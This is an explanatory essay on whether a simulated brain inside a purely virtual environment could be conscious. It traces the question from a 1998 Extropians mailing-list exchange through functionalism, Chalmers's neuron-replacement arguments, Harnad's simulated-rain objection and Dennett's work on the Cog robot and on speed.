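# Can a simulated brain in a virtual environment be conscious, and must the environment be the real world?

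## The question and where it came from

A brain simulation is a running program whose states and transitions correspond to those of a brain at some chosen level of detail. A virtual environment is a computed world that supplies the simulated brain's inputs and changes in response to its outputs. A sealed simulation runs the two together with no input from outside the program. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a system could be conscious. Some deny that any program could be. Others accept that a simulated brain might be conscious, but only if it interacts with physical surroundings outside the computation, for instance through cameras and motors. That condition rules out the sealed simulation, and the dispute is over whether there is any other reason to accept it.

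Subscribers to Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, argued over this condition in a few short messages in November 1998.

### The 1998 exchange

The thread had started with distributed computing and the Mailman, a character in Vernor Vinge's story *True Names* who answers questions slowly, as if by post. The Mailman reminded Timothy Bates (1998), a psychologist at Macquarie University in Sydney, of a computer made of people passing notes. This led Bates to "Turing functionalism", the view that any machine running the right program would be conscious, however it is built. He pictured the program running on paper tape for millennia until someone cuts the tape, and asked whether the machine had been half conscious or never conscious.

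Bates had put the question to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who answered "yes and no". As Bates understood it, Dennett leaned towards yes but thought interaction critical, because intelligence is embedded in a machine's environment as well as in its hardware. He therefore doubted that a paper-tape machine could be conscious. The environment on which consciousness depends would be "invisible to it", which Bates compared to a Nyquist limit. In signal processing, a device that samples a signal at regular intervals cannot recover frequencies above half its sampling rate. Similarly, a machine that needs a century to work through one second of brain activity would miss people and weather that came and went between its steps.

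Hal Finney (1998) replied the next day that he did not understand the view. He asked whether Dennett would predict that a person put into a complete sensory deprivation booth would instantly become unconscious. Finney thought it obvious that the person would stay conscious, though perhaps with hallucinations after a while. He added that the Turing machine could in any case run "a modest VR simulation" alongside the brain simulation to give the brain something to interact with. He wrote that insisting on the "real world" after that "would seem absurd."

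The virtual reality proposal, though only one sentence long, addresses both of the doubts that Bates's report ties together, that a simulated brain lacks an environment and that it is too slow for the existing one. A computed world can run at whatever pace the simulated brain runs. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what copying a brain into software would require, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) likewise slow the environment model down to match a slow simulated brain. Nothing in that world then happens too fast for the brain to register. Someone who still objects has to explain why the environment should be physical.

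All of this comes second-hand from Bates, who was recalling a conversation. He hedged with "I think he said yes" and noted that he did not share the view. His account also moves from intelligence to consciousness without an argument connecting them, and it is hard to know whether Dennett or Bates made that move. Dennett's published arguments about speed and simulated worlds are a better guide to what he believed.

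### What the terms mean

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a brick. The word does not mean intelligence, self-knowledge or the ability to hold a conversation, although a conscious system may have all of these.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a simplified account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, that produces the belief that the body is damaged and the desire for the state to stop, and that leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play that role, but a Martian with a silicon state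 that played the same role would also be in pain.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer devised by the mathematician Alan Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as having a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which can hold exactly one symbol. At each step the machine reads a square, and its current state and that symbol together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Given enough time, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary digital computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom base the theoretical possibility of copying a brain into software on a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical process computes. If that is true and brain activity is such a function, Bates's paper tape could run a brain, though a single thought would take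 longer than a human lifetime.

The established doctrine closest to Turing functionalism is machine state functionalism, which philosophers associate chiefly with Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. On this view, a complete table of rules describes any creature with a mind. Each rule has the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>." (Putnam preferred a version with probabilities in place of fixed transitions.) Mental states are the states S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub> in the table. Because the table contains inputs, this kind of functionalist already agrees that a mind responds to input. But the symbol I<sub>j</sub> does not specify where the input came from. The account of pain is different because it mentions bodily injury and wincing, which a reader could take to be events in a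 physical body. Much of the later disagreement between functionalists depends on which of these two ways of specifying inputs they adopt.

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces its internal causal dynamics. They formalize this by treating a brain as a system with state x, input I and output O, where x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the program's states have been matched one to one with the brain's. Since brains are noisy and probably chaotic, no copy would follow the original's path exactly, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. *State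 of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between simulation and emulation.

The brain simulation in Finney's thought experiment must be the stricter kind, because a functionalist cares about the causal roles of inner states, and a program that merely produced the right outputs might have no such states. Nobody has built such a simulation of a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain.

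Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system with three parts. A brain emulator produces motor signals, a body simulator turns them into movements of a virtual body, and an environment simulator works out the effects of those movements and sends sensory information back through the body. They also distinguish an adequate environment from a convincing one. An adequate environment provides enough input for the brain to be active and to interact in a way that outsiders can assess; they thought in 2008 that video game engines already came close to this. A convincing environment is one that the simulated person would find hard or impossible to tell from reality. Finney's "modest" simulation only has to be adequate, because his argument requires an environment that responds to the simulated person's actions, whether or not that person would mistake it for reality.

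### Three readings of "consciousness needs an environment"

The claim that consciousness needs an environment could mean that a system is conscious only while it interacts with something. It could also mean that the system must have interacted with something at some time, perhaps while it was developing, or that what it interacts with must be physical. People in the 1998 thread switched between these meanings, sometimes without noticing.

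Finney's deprivation booth bears on whether consciousness requires present interaction, since a person in the booth has very little and, if Finney is right, remains conscious. Michael Lorrey replied with a case about past interaction. Lorrey (1998) wrote that a fetus lives in "a remarkable sensory deprivation chamber", and he doubted that anyone knew of a fetus that was aware and thinking. He held that human beings become aware only some weeks or months after birth, once they have had time to organize their sensory input. Lorrey offered no evidence for this timetable, but his example is still useful because the adult in the booth and the fetus both have little input now, while the adult had much more in the past. If only the adult is conscious, the reason could be past interaction or the maturity of the adult's brain.

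In his second message (1998), Finney granted that this might be so but denied that it mattered, because he had taken the question to be about interaction in the present. Even if a program that produces consciousness can only be developed through contact with an environment, the program still exists afterwards, and one can still ask whether running it on a Turing machine produces consciousness. Past interaction would then be a way of making the program. A Turing functionalist would find this reply hard to reject, because on that view two machines running the same program from the same state cannot differ in consciousness, whatever their pasts. The reply is weaker against someone who thinks a mind's history is part of what makes it the mind it is, but that person has already rejected Turing functionalism.

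The reply matters in practice because Sandberg and Bostrom expect a brain simulation to be made by scanning a particular brain and building a software model of its structure. If the brain belonged to an adult, decades of contact with physical things would have shaped the connections in the model. A copied adult living in a virtual world would therefore meet a requirement of past physical contact, unless a further clause excluded such copies. The requirement would clearly exclude only a simulated brain that had grown up in a virtual world.

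Another subscriber, Mark Crosby (1998), objected that the source of the program does matter if that source is a running interaction with the environment. He cited the computer scientist Peter Wegner, who had argued the year before that interactive systems can do more than Turing machines. Wegner reasoned that a Turing machine's input is all on its tape at the start, whereas agents outside an interactive system's control can always add to its input. Crosby was trying to support the requirement without relying on the disputed case, but his argument has two gaps. First, Wegner's claim is about what systems can compute, and Crosby did not explain why it would also apply to experience. Second, even if Wegner is right, the input only has to come from something outside the program's control, which need not be the simulated brain's physical surroundings. A person typing unpredictably into a virtual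 environment would provide the same kind of open-ended input as a street does for a robot.

A student's question from June 2000 separates the readings more clearly than anything in the thread. Adam Boardman (2000) wrote to a course list run by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who holds that a mind needs real sensors. Boardman imagined a robot that can do everything a person can. Someone removes its sensors and limbs and connects the same inputs and outputs to computers that simulate an identical environment. "Have we killed it?" he asked. Would the robot have failed to develop a mind without the real world, or would moving into a virtual one make it lose the mind it had? Someone who thinks a mind needs physical contact with the world could accept either claim without the other, and different reasons might support each. The first concerns what it takes to acquire a mind, while the second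 implies that a mind could vanish at the switch even though no signal reaching the robot's processor had changed.

### Four arrangements

Subjects can be physical or simulated, and so can the worlds they deal with. That gives four combinations.

| | Physical world | Virtual world |
|---|---|---|
| Physical brain | A person in ordinary life | A living brain that gets all its input from a computer |
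| Simulated brain | A brain simulation controlling a robot | A sealed simulation |

Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue objects to everything in the lower row, including the robot. The real-world requirement instead rules out everything in the right-hand column, including a living human brain fed a computed world. This is a problem for anyone who wants the requirement to exclude only the sealed simulation. Most people's intuition is that the living brain would go on having experiences, which is what makes the idea frightening. A person wearing a virtual reality headset is only a partial example, since they still sense gravity, the air and their own heartbeat.

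There is also no sharp line between the columns. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a virtual world can have links to the outside, such as external information projected into it. A simulated brain might then see live video of a real street through a virtual window. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires contact with the physical world has to say how much contact is enough, and whether the brain would lose consciousness if someone cut the link.

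The word "physical" also complicates the requirement. The computer running a sealed simulation is physical, and so are the memory cells that store the state of the virtual world. When the simulated brain moves a virtual hand, one set of physical events in the machine causes another, so in that sense the brain already interacts with something physical. Anyone defending the requirement therefore has to specify physical surroundings outside the computation and explain why being outside makes the difference.

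### Principled and ad hoc requirements

Whether a requirement is principled or ad hoc depends on whether it follows from a reason within the theory that would hold even if nobody had thought of the sealed simulation, and on whether it applies to humans and machines in the same way.

The philosopher Jeroen Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, explains the first condition with an old example. A theory holds that all bread nourishes, but in August 1951 several people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One repair is to say that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village in that month. The exception is true, but the repair is still a textbook case of an ad hoc one. Another repair is to say that bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, that ergot is a poison, and that the village's bread contained ergot. Both repairs exclude the same loaves,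 but the second explains why those loaves did not nourish. Smid concludes that a solution is ad hoc when it does not diagnose the problem or lacks a good explanation, in a situation where one could reasonably ask for both.

Smid rejects the more familiar idea that "ad hoc" means "lacking independent evidence". When astronomers postulated Neptune, their only evidence was the irregular motion of Uranus that the planet was meant to explain, and there is no sign that they thought the hypothesis ad hoc. In *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), Samuel Schindler instead calls a hypothesis ad hoc when it does not cohere with the theory it is supposed to rescue or with the background theories of the time. The two accounts differ, but they have similar implications for a functionalist, who must explain what physical surroundings contribute in a way that fits the claim that a mental state's causal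 role makes it the state it is. Demanding a separate experiment to show that virtual worlds extinguish experience would be too much.

The claim that the right program makes a machine conscious unless the world it interacts with is virtual has the same form as the exception for Pont-Saint-Esprit. To turn it into an explanation like the ergot one, a defender would have to name what a virtual world lacks. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, including a connection that gives internal symbols their meaning, a fact about which computation the machine is really carrying out, and a living body to maintain.

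The condition about humans comes from Finney, who wrote that it makes little sense to demand interaction of a Turing machine "when it seems not to apply to people." Equal treatment still allows different verdicts on a person in a float tank and a program without input, because the person's body still sends signals to the brain, and there may be good grounds for a theory to count those signals. The theory must then give the same verdict on a human brain that has lost those signals as it gives on the program. A defender of the interaction requirement can also consistently hold that a human brain in a fully computed world would not be conscious, though evidence might count against that claim.

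A requirement that fails on both counts has no support, though it may still be true, as the exception about the village's bread was. Even a requirement that passes could be false, since the theory it follows from may be wrong.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and the philosopher Shuqin Ma argue that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then any physical system that really has the same organisation as a conscious one is conscious too, and anyone who denies this of a simulation must identify the structure it lacks. Kanai and Ma accept that the organisation may extend beyond the brain. If a theory makes the body and its surroundings part of what constitutes a mind, a simulation has to include counterparts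 of them, which can include a "virtual or physical body". So even if minds are embodied and embedded in a world, that alone does not count against a sealed simulation that contains a body and a world. But the argument is conditional. If physical surroundings play some part in consciousness that no computed counterpart could play, a sealed simulation would lack a necessary part of the organisation, and defenders of the real-world requirement need to say what that part is.

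## Why functionalists expect a simulated brain to be conscious

The functionalist case for a conscious simulation is short.

1. Any system with the same fine-grained causal organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences.
2. A running brain simulation can have the same fine-grained causal organisation as a conscious brain.
3. Therefore, a running brain simulation can have the same experiences as a conscious brain.

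In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers calls premise 1 the principle of organisational invariance and gives the best-known arguments for it. He argues for premise 2 in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 but not published until 2012.

Functionalists who define pain by its causal role, and so count the silicon Martian as in pain, need almost no further argument for premise 1. Chalmers, who does not define experience this way, claims only that in the actual world, as a matter of natural law, the same organisation always comes with the same experience. He calls this "nonreductive functionalism", and it is compatible with some forms of property dualism, the view that experience is a non-physical property of physical things. This weaker claim is enough to argue that a simulated brain would be conscious, and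 the arguments for it are addressed to people who reject the functionalist's definition of pain.

### What has to be the same

Chalmers specifies a causal organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on outside inputs, and the rules that give the outputs. He doesn't specify what the components are made of. Suppose three cells can each be active or quiet. Cell A becomes active if B and C were both active a moment ago, B becomes active if A was, and C becomes active if A or B was. Three neurons with the right connections would follow these rules, and so would three relays, or three people who raise flags when they see the right flags go up.

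The organisation has to be specified in enough detail to determine everything the system does and would do in other circumstances. For a brain, the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough, though a coarser level might be too. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin could have the same wiring as someone who is awake without having the same experiences.

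Premise 2 depends on the fact that a list of components, states and rules also describes a computation. Chalmers represents a brain's state as a list of values, one for each part, and adds a rule for updating each value. A machine carries out this computation only if it has a distinct physical part for each value and those parts reliably cause one another to change as the rule requires. Such a machine shares the brain's causal organisation by definition.

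Brain activity might not be computable, in which case premise 2 would be false. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that quantum gravity has effects in the brain that no computer can simulate, but Chalmers finds no sign of this in current physics. A more ordinary worry is that quantities in the brain vary continuously, while a digital simulation rounds them off. Chalmers answers, much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that rounding errors do not matter if they are smaller than the brain's own noise.

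Organisational invariance could be true even if premise 2 were false. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with the hypothesis that only neurons and their supporting cells could have a brain's organisation. If so, there could be no silicon copies for the principle to apply to.

### Block's nation

The philosopher Ned Block proposed the most famous counterexample to premise 1 in the 1970s. He imagined the people of China using walkie-talkies to reproduce the functional organisation of a brain. Block thought it bizarre to suppose that this would create a group mind separate from the minds of the people taking part. John Searle made the same point with water pipes and wind machines. If the nation has no experience of its own, the right organisation does not guarantee experience. Philosophers call the possibility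 of having the right organisation without experience "absent qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The example that started Bates thinking about Turing functionalism, in which people pass notes, is a smaller version of Block's case.

Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do. This shows that strangeness is weak evidence against the nation being conscious. It gives no reason to think the nation is conscious, since our first-hand knowledge that brains produce experience doesn't extend to nations. Chalmers accepts that trading intuitions won't settle the dispute, and offers the replacement arguments as a way to resolve it.

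### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose that a silicon copy of a person's brain, which Chalmers calls Robot, has the same organisation as the original but no experience at all. Now imagine a surgeon turning the person into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones in return. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can communicate digitally, so only chips next to remaining neurons need to handle chemical signals. The surgeon continues until no neurons remain. Because each chip does what its neuron did, the brain's organisation and the person's behaviour stay the same throughout.

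Chalmers sets this thought experiment at a basketball game. The original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. For the sake of argument, Chalmers assumes that Robot experiences none of this, so the experience must disappear at some point between the original person and Robot.

Consciousness might vanish suddenly. Replacing a single neuron would then end a rich field of experience, and the surgeon could turn the person's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. If the surgeon worked in smaller steps, the change would depend on a few molecules. Chalmers objects that the laws of nature contain no such jumps anywhere else, and that any particular location for the jump would be arbitrary.

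Alternatively, the experience might fade. Joe, a person somewhere in the middle, sees pale pink where the original saw bright red, hears a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge in his head. But Joe has the same organisation as the original, so he exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is sincere, since every process that forms his judgements works as it did before. Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. When someone grows drowsy, their experience fades, but their functioning fades with it. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but the damage has also affected how they form beliefs, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

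In Searle's version, the patient notices midway through the replacement that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that no physical process in the patient's brain corresponds to this new thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

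If experience neither vanishes nor fades during the replacement, Robot is conscious. Robot might still see blue where the original person saw red, but Chalmers has a second argument against that possibility. He divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so the experiences at two or more neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although only a tenth of the brain changes between one stage and the next. The surgeon builds the silicon version of that tenth, installs it as a backup beside the living tissue and adds a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue or back again. The person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way.

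Chalmers adds that anyone who accepts such "dancing qualia" has to worry that they are already happening. The molecules in a living neuron change constantly without affecting what the neuron does. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experience could be shifting from moment to moment without their noticing. In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing argument the stronger of the two, but according to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to think the fading argument is stronger.

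The same method applies to Block's nation. The surgeon could replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips, or with normal-sized people who communicate with the body by radio. One person could take over a neighbour's job, and then another's, keeping written records, until a single clerk maintained the whole pattern as marks on paper. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organisation survives, so does the experience, though it belongs to the whole system and not to the clerk. On this view, Bates's paper-tape machine could be conscious.

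Chalmers acknowledges a gap in the switching argument. Nobody could expect a normal brain to keep working with a very slow circuit switched into it, so the test has to use a version of the slow system that runs at normal speed. This leaves open the possibility that a change of speed alone alters experience. The argument also cannot rule out that two physically identical brains have different experiences because their pasts differ. Chalmers finds both ideas coherent but arbitrary. A past that had left no trace in the present brain would have to affect present experience directly, across the intervening years. Someone who wants to exclude the paper-tape machine because it is slow, or a simulated brain because it has never lived among physical things, therefore needs a separate argument.

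### Ways to resist

Chalmers does not claim to have proved the principle. Both arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in their own experience, and they show that anyone who denies the principle has to give up that assumption.

Several philosophers are willing to give up that assumption. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same, it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. Block has more recently objected to describing Joe as healthy, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience give badly wrong results, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers denies this because Joe has the same organisation as the original person, but whether organisation settles such matters is the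 point in dispute. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory also gives some scientific support for separating experience from judgement. It holds that local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even if the person cannot report it. If that is right, healthy people may regularly have experiences that their introspection misses.

Another response is to defend the sudden disappearance. Mogensen discusses a model by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

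dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L tracks the number of active neurons. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the steady values. The stable one with experience present is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, which exists only while L is above −1/4. As L falls from 0 to that point, H declines from 1 to about 0.71. Below it the only steady value is zero, so a tiny further loss of neurons makes experience collapse. The model shows that smooth laws can produce a cliff. But Mogensen points out that its inventors give no positive reason to think experience obeys an equation like this, and that H still passes through every intermediate value on its way down. For that short time, at least, the person would be in Joe's position.

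In a response that is harder to answer, Mogensen concedes more to Chalmers. Mogensen keeps the assumption that conscious people can judge their own experience accurately, and argues that nobody in the series is ever both conscious and badly wrong about their experience. The experience of the game might just be a particular pattern of activity spread across the brain. If so, as chips replace neurons, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold a speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze statue stands on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he certainly has no other, so he never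 sees pale pink. It is also not true of any single neuron that experience was present before its removal and absent afterwards.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, there must be a last conscious stage, with vivid experience right up to it. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes out a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until the sentence is illegible. If experiences represent the world as sentences do, their medium could decay in the same way while the colours in the experience stayed vivid.

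The response has a problem if the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that handle vision and leaves the others alone. Joe would presumably still hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing, while insisting that he could see. Mogensen wants to avoid exactly this kind of error, so he also needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. If holism is true, Joe cannot determinately hear the crowd and feel his headache while it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. This is a strange result, since replacing the visual neurons could make it indeterminate whether Joe has a headache. But Chalmers accepts a form of holism too. One of the main reasons for rejecting holism is the kind of evidence behind Lamme's theory, but that evidence weakens the assumption about introspection.

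Mogensen shows that someone who already thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity can keep that view without accepting anything absurd about Joe. The argument is not evidence that the view is correct. It is also of little use to a functionalist who would accept that a simulated brain is conscious in a robot but not in a virtual world, because that functionalist already agrees that consciousness does not require living tissue.

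### Simulated rain

A simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad have both used examples like this to argue that a simulated mind would not be a mind.

Chalmers replies that whether a simulation has a property of the thing it simulates depends on the property. He calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. Flying is not one, since an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal organisation as one in the air. Digestion is not one either, since a stomach gradually replaced with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern would eventually stop breaking down food. Rain and hurricanes need water and air, so simulating them doesn't produce them. But a simulated calculator does add, because addition is an organisational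 invariant. Chalmers concludes from the replacement arguments that experience is one too.

Harnad (2012) disagrees in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a reply to Chalmers's paper. He accepts that a computer can model almost any physical process, and that the model can fully explain how the process works, but he denies that running the model reproduces the process. A simulated furnace heats only a simulated house, a simulated heart pumps "symbolic blood", and nothing orbits anything in a simulated solar system. The computer has the causal structure of circuits executing a program, and the equations that govern circuits differ from those that govern planets. Harnad compares such a model to the formula x² + y² = r², which captures the structure of a circle exactly but is not round.

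Harnad notes that nobody mistakes the motion of a simulated planet for real motion, because anyone can see that nothing is moving. Only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so a simulated brain can seem to have everything a real brain has. But feeling might be a "dynamical" property, which depends, like heat or motion, on the right kind of physical process, not on the right program. Harnad does not insist that the process be biological, and he allows that a synthetic device might feel.

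Chalmers responds to the general objection in his paper, though he was addressing Searle and Harnad's earlier work. A program on a page is only a formal description, but a running program is a physical system in which voltages act on one another much as neurons do. If that system is built to share the brain's pattern of causes, the pattern is really there. Harnad would accept that the voltages are real but still ask why a system with that pattern should feel anything. He thinks the switching argument cannot show that it would, because the argument is circular. Chalmers stipulates that the two circuits have the same effects on everything else, so the person would never report a change, even if the switch turned feeling off completely.

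Harnad is right that the silence proves nothing by itself. Chalmers also has to assume that someone paying attention would notice a large change. Harnad's objection to that assumption is strongest for a switch between feeling and no feeling, because once the feeling stops, nobody is left to notice. It is weaker for the switch from red to blue, and for Joe, because in those cases a conscious person is attending to the experience throughout. Harnad has to say that such a person could be completely mistaken. That may be true, but he offers no evidence that feeling belongs with heat and motion, and argues only that Chalmers has not ruled this out. Carrying out the operation would not settle the question, because on both views the person would report a steady red throughout.

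Whichever of them is right, the comparison with rain does not support the real-world requirement. A simulated solar system is not a real one because it contains no moving planets, and connecting the computer to a camera would not add any. If simulating feeling, like simulating motion, does not produce the real thing, then a simulated brain has no feeling whether it is in a robot's head or a virtual world. Harnad therefore needs a separate argument for his claim that a mind must have real sensors.

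### How philosophers divide

No view of consciousness commanded a majority in the most recent PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited completed in October and November 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33.0 per cent of the 1,020 who answered a question about consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism. This made it the most popular of the five options, ahead of dualism at 22.0 per cent; the others were eliminativism, identity theory and panpsychism. Another question was whether a person whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would survive or die. Of 1,016 respondents, 27.5 per cent chose survival and 54.2 per cent death, but a philosopher who chose death could still expect the upload to be conscious and think it would be someone else. On a more relevant question, about which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 per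 cent of 1,092 respondents accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, while 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it. None of the three questions mentioned a virtual environment. Most of those who answered had also volunteered for extra questions, so they may not be typical even of the people who took the survey. The results are also poor evidence about which view is true.

### From the brain to its surroundings

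In the replacement arguments, Chalmers keeps the changing brain connected to a body that senses and moves in the ordinary world. The arguments therefore directly support the conclusion that a silicon brain in such a body would be conscious. Extending that conclusion to the sealed simulation takes another step, and the size of that step depends on how much of the world a functionalist counts as part of the mind.

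Chalmers accepts that some mental properties depend on the surroundings as well as the brain. For example, someone who knows that it is raining would not know it if it were dry, even if their brain were in the same state. The right computation can supply only what the brain supplies to such properties, and the environment must supply the rest, for people as well as machines. But Chalmers thinks experience depends only on what happens in the brain. If so, it makes no difference to experience whether a signal comes from a real street or a simulated one, as long as the signal is the same.

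The switch can test this too. Suppose a person sees through a camera connected to the optic nerve, and an engineer adds a computer that produces exactly the same signals. Switching between the camera and the computer changes nothing in the brain, not even what it is made of. If the person's visual experience disappeared whenever the computer took over, they would keep describing it in detail. Anyone who found it incredible that a person could miss a change from red to blue has at least as much reason to find this incredible. This won't persuade someone who shares Harnad's or Block's doubts about introspection, but those doubts only make the disappearance possible and give no reason to expect it.

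For functionalists who count the body and its surroundings as part of the mind, the simulation must include counterparts of those too, as Kanai and Ma point out. Simulated rain doesn't make anything in the real world wet, but it changes the simulated skin as real rain changes real skin, and the simulated skin sends the corresponding signals to the simulated brain. If only the pattern of causes matters, the rain doesn't need to do anything else. A functionalist who disagrees has to explain why material matters outside the skull but not inside it.

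Neither route shows that every virtual world would support consciousness. Organisational invariance applies to systems that are in corresponding states and receive corresponding inputs. The "modest" world that Finney suggested would not send a brain the signals that a city street sends, so a simulated person in it would not have the experiences of someone walking down the street. They would have whatever experiences a living brain would have if it received the same sparse signals, and would lose consciousness if the living brain would. The principle does not settle what a living brain would experience on such input, or whether it would stay conscious.

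## Dennett on speed, interaction and the difficulty of simulating a world

Daniel Dennett was a functionalist who believed that a mind needs surroundings to deal with, so his published work is a good place to look for any functionalist reason to insist on the physical world. In the decade or so before Bates's message, he wrote about robots, slow minds and simulated worlds. He often preferred the physical world to a simulated one, mostly for reasons of engineering and resources.

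### The robot Cog

Dennett addresses the question most directly in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997), an essay about Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein were building at MIT with Dennett on the team. Many people in artificial intelligence thought robotics a waste of money. Economists test their models without building tiny robotic Wall Streets, and biologists had learned a good deal from imaginary creatures that forage in imaginary environments. Dennett therefore found it rather surprising that the Cog team was conceding something to critics who said that consciousness requires a body in the real world. His reason for the concession was a hunch that designers who never have to make a machine look after itself among real things will overlook or misunderstand the deepest problems. He denied that a real body provides "some special vital juice" that a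 virtual world lacks.

Cog, which had cameras for eyes, two arms and no legs, gave its designers plenty of such problems. Brooks worried that the noise of its motors would interfere with its hearing. Wear and tear would knock its eyes out of alignment, so its software had to tolerate imprecise aim. Its arm joints were springy, and for delicate work it would have to learn to steady an elbow on the table, as people do. A programmer could include all of these problems in a simulated robot, but would have to think of each one first.

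Dennett also hoped that the real world would save the team some work. A machine that deals with people on human terms needs millions of facts about the world. Programmers can write them in by hand, or the machine can learn them itself. Cog was to have a long infancy in which untrained visitors could spend hours trying to teach it.

These are reasons to build a robot when designing a mind from scratch, but they do not count against a mind made in another way. A brain simulation made by scanning a real brain would mostly avoid the danger Dennett had in mind, because its makers would copy a design that evolution and an upbringing among real things had already tested. They would copy even the parts they did not understand.

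When Dennett presented the Cog material in 1994, the philosopher Fred Dretske asked him about an apparent contradiction. Dennett had implied that an exact duplicate of a conscious being would be conscious whatever its situation, but later seemed to make the situation essential. Dennett answered that even an atom-for-atom duplicate would have to be in some environment, and that a system is situated as soon as it acts. This is a weak condition, since a simulated brain that moves a virtual hand is acting on something, although Dretske did not ask about that case.

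Cog did not settle whether the hunch was right. Brooks told MIT News (1994) that he would know the team had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. By March 1998, according to MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot*, he doubted that he would live to see his ultimate goal, a robot like Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003. In *The attentional spotlight*, Bryson (2006) describes the project from a graduate student's viewpoint and writes that it had not fully achieved one of its aims, which was to test Dennett's multiple drafts theory. On this theory, many processes in the brain revise their contents in parallel, and there is no central place where consciousness happens.

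### Why speed matters

The speed argument that Bates half remembered is in an earlier paper, *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987), which responds to Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rule book. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind. Dennett thinks the right program would be enough, but he defends a claim that is easy to confuse with Searle's, that perhaps no electronic computer could control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being, because the right program might run too slowly on anything but a brain.

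Dennett argues from cases in which a different design could do the same computation but would take longer. In a two-dimensional world, five things cannot all be wired to one another without wires crossing. A flat brain could still work if signals took turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights, but it would be slower. Likewise, a computer that does one thing at a time can compute whatever a parallel machine can, but it takes longer. Dennett then speculates that each neuron might use its own molecules to compute, in which case an electronic model of the neuron could run slower than the original. He calls this argument "inconclusive at best", and reports that the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him slow diffusion inside the cell would cancel any time the molecules saved.

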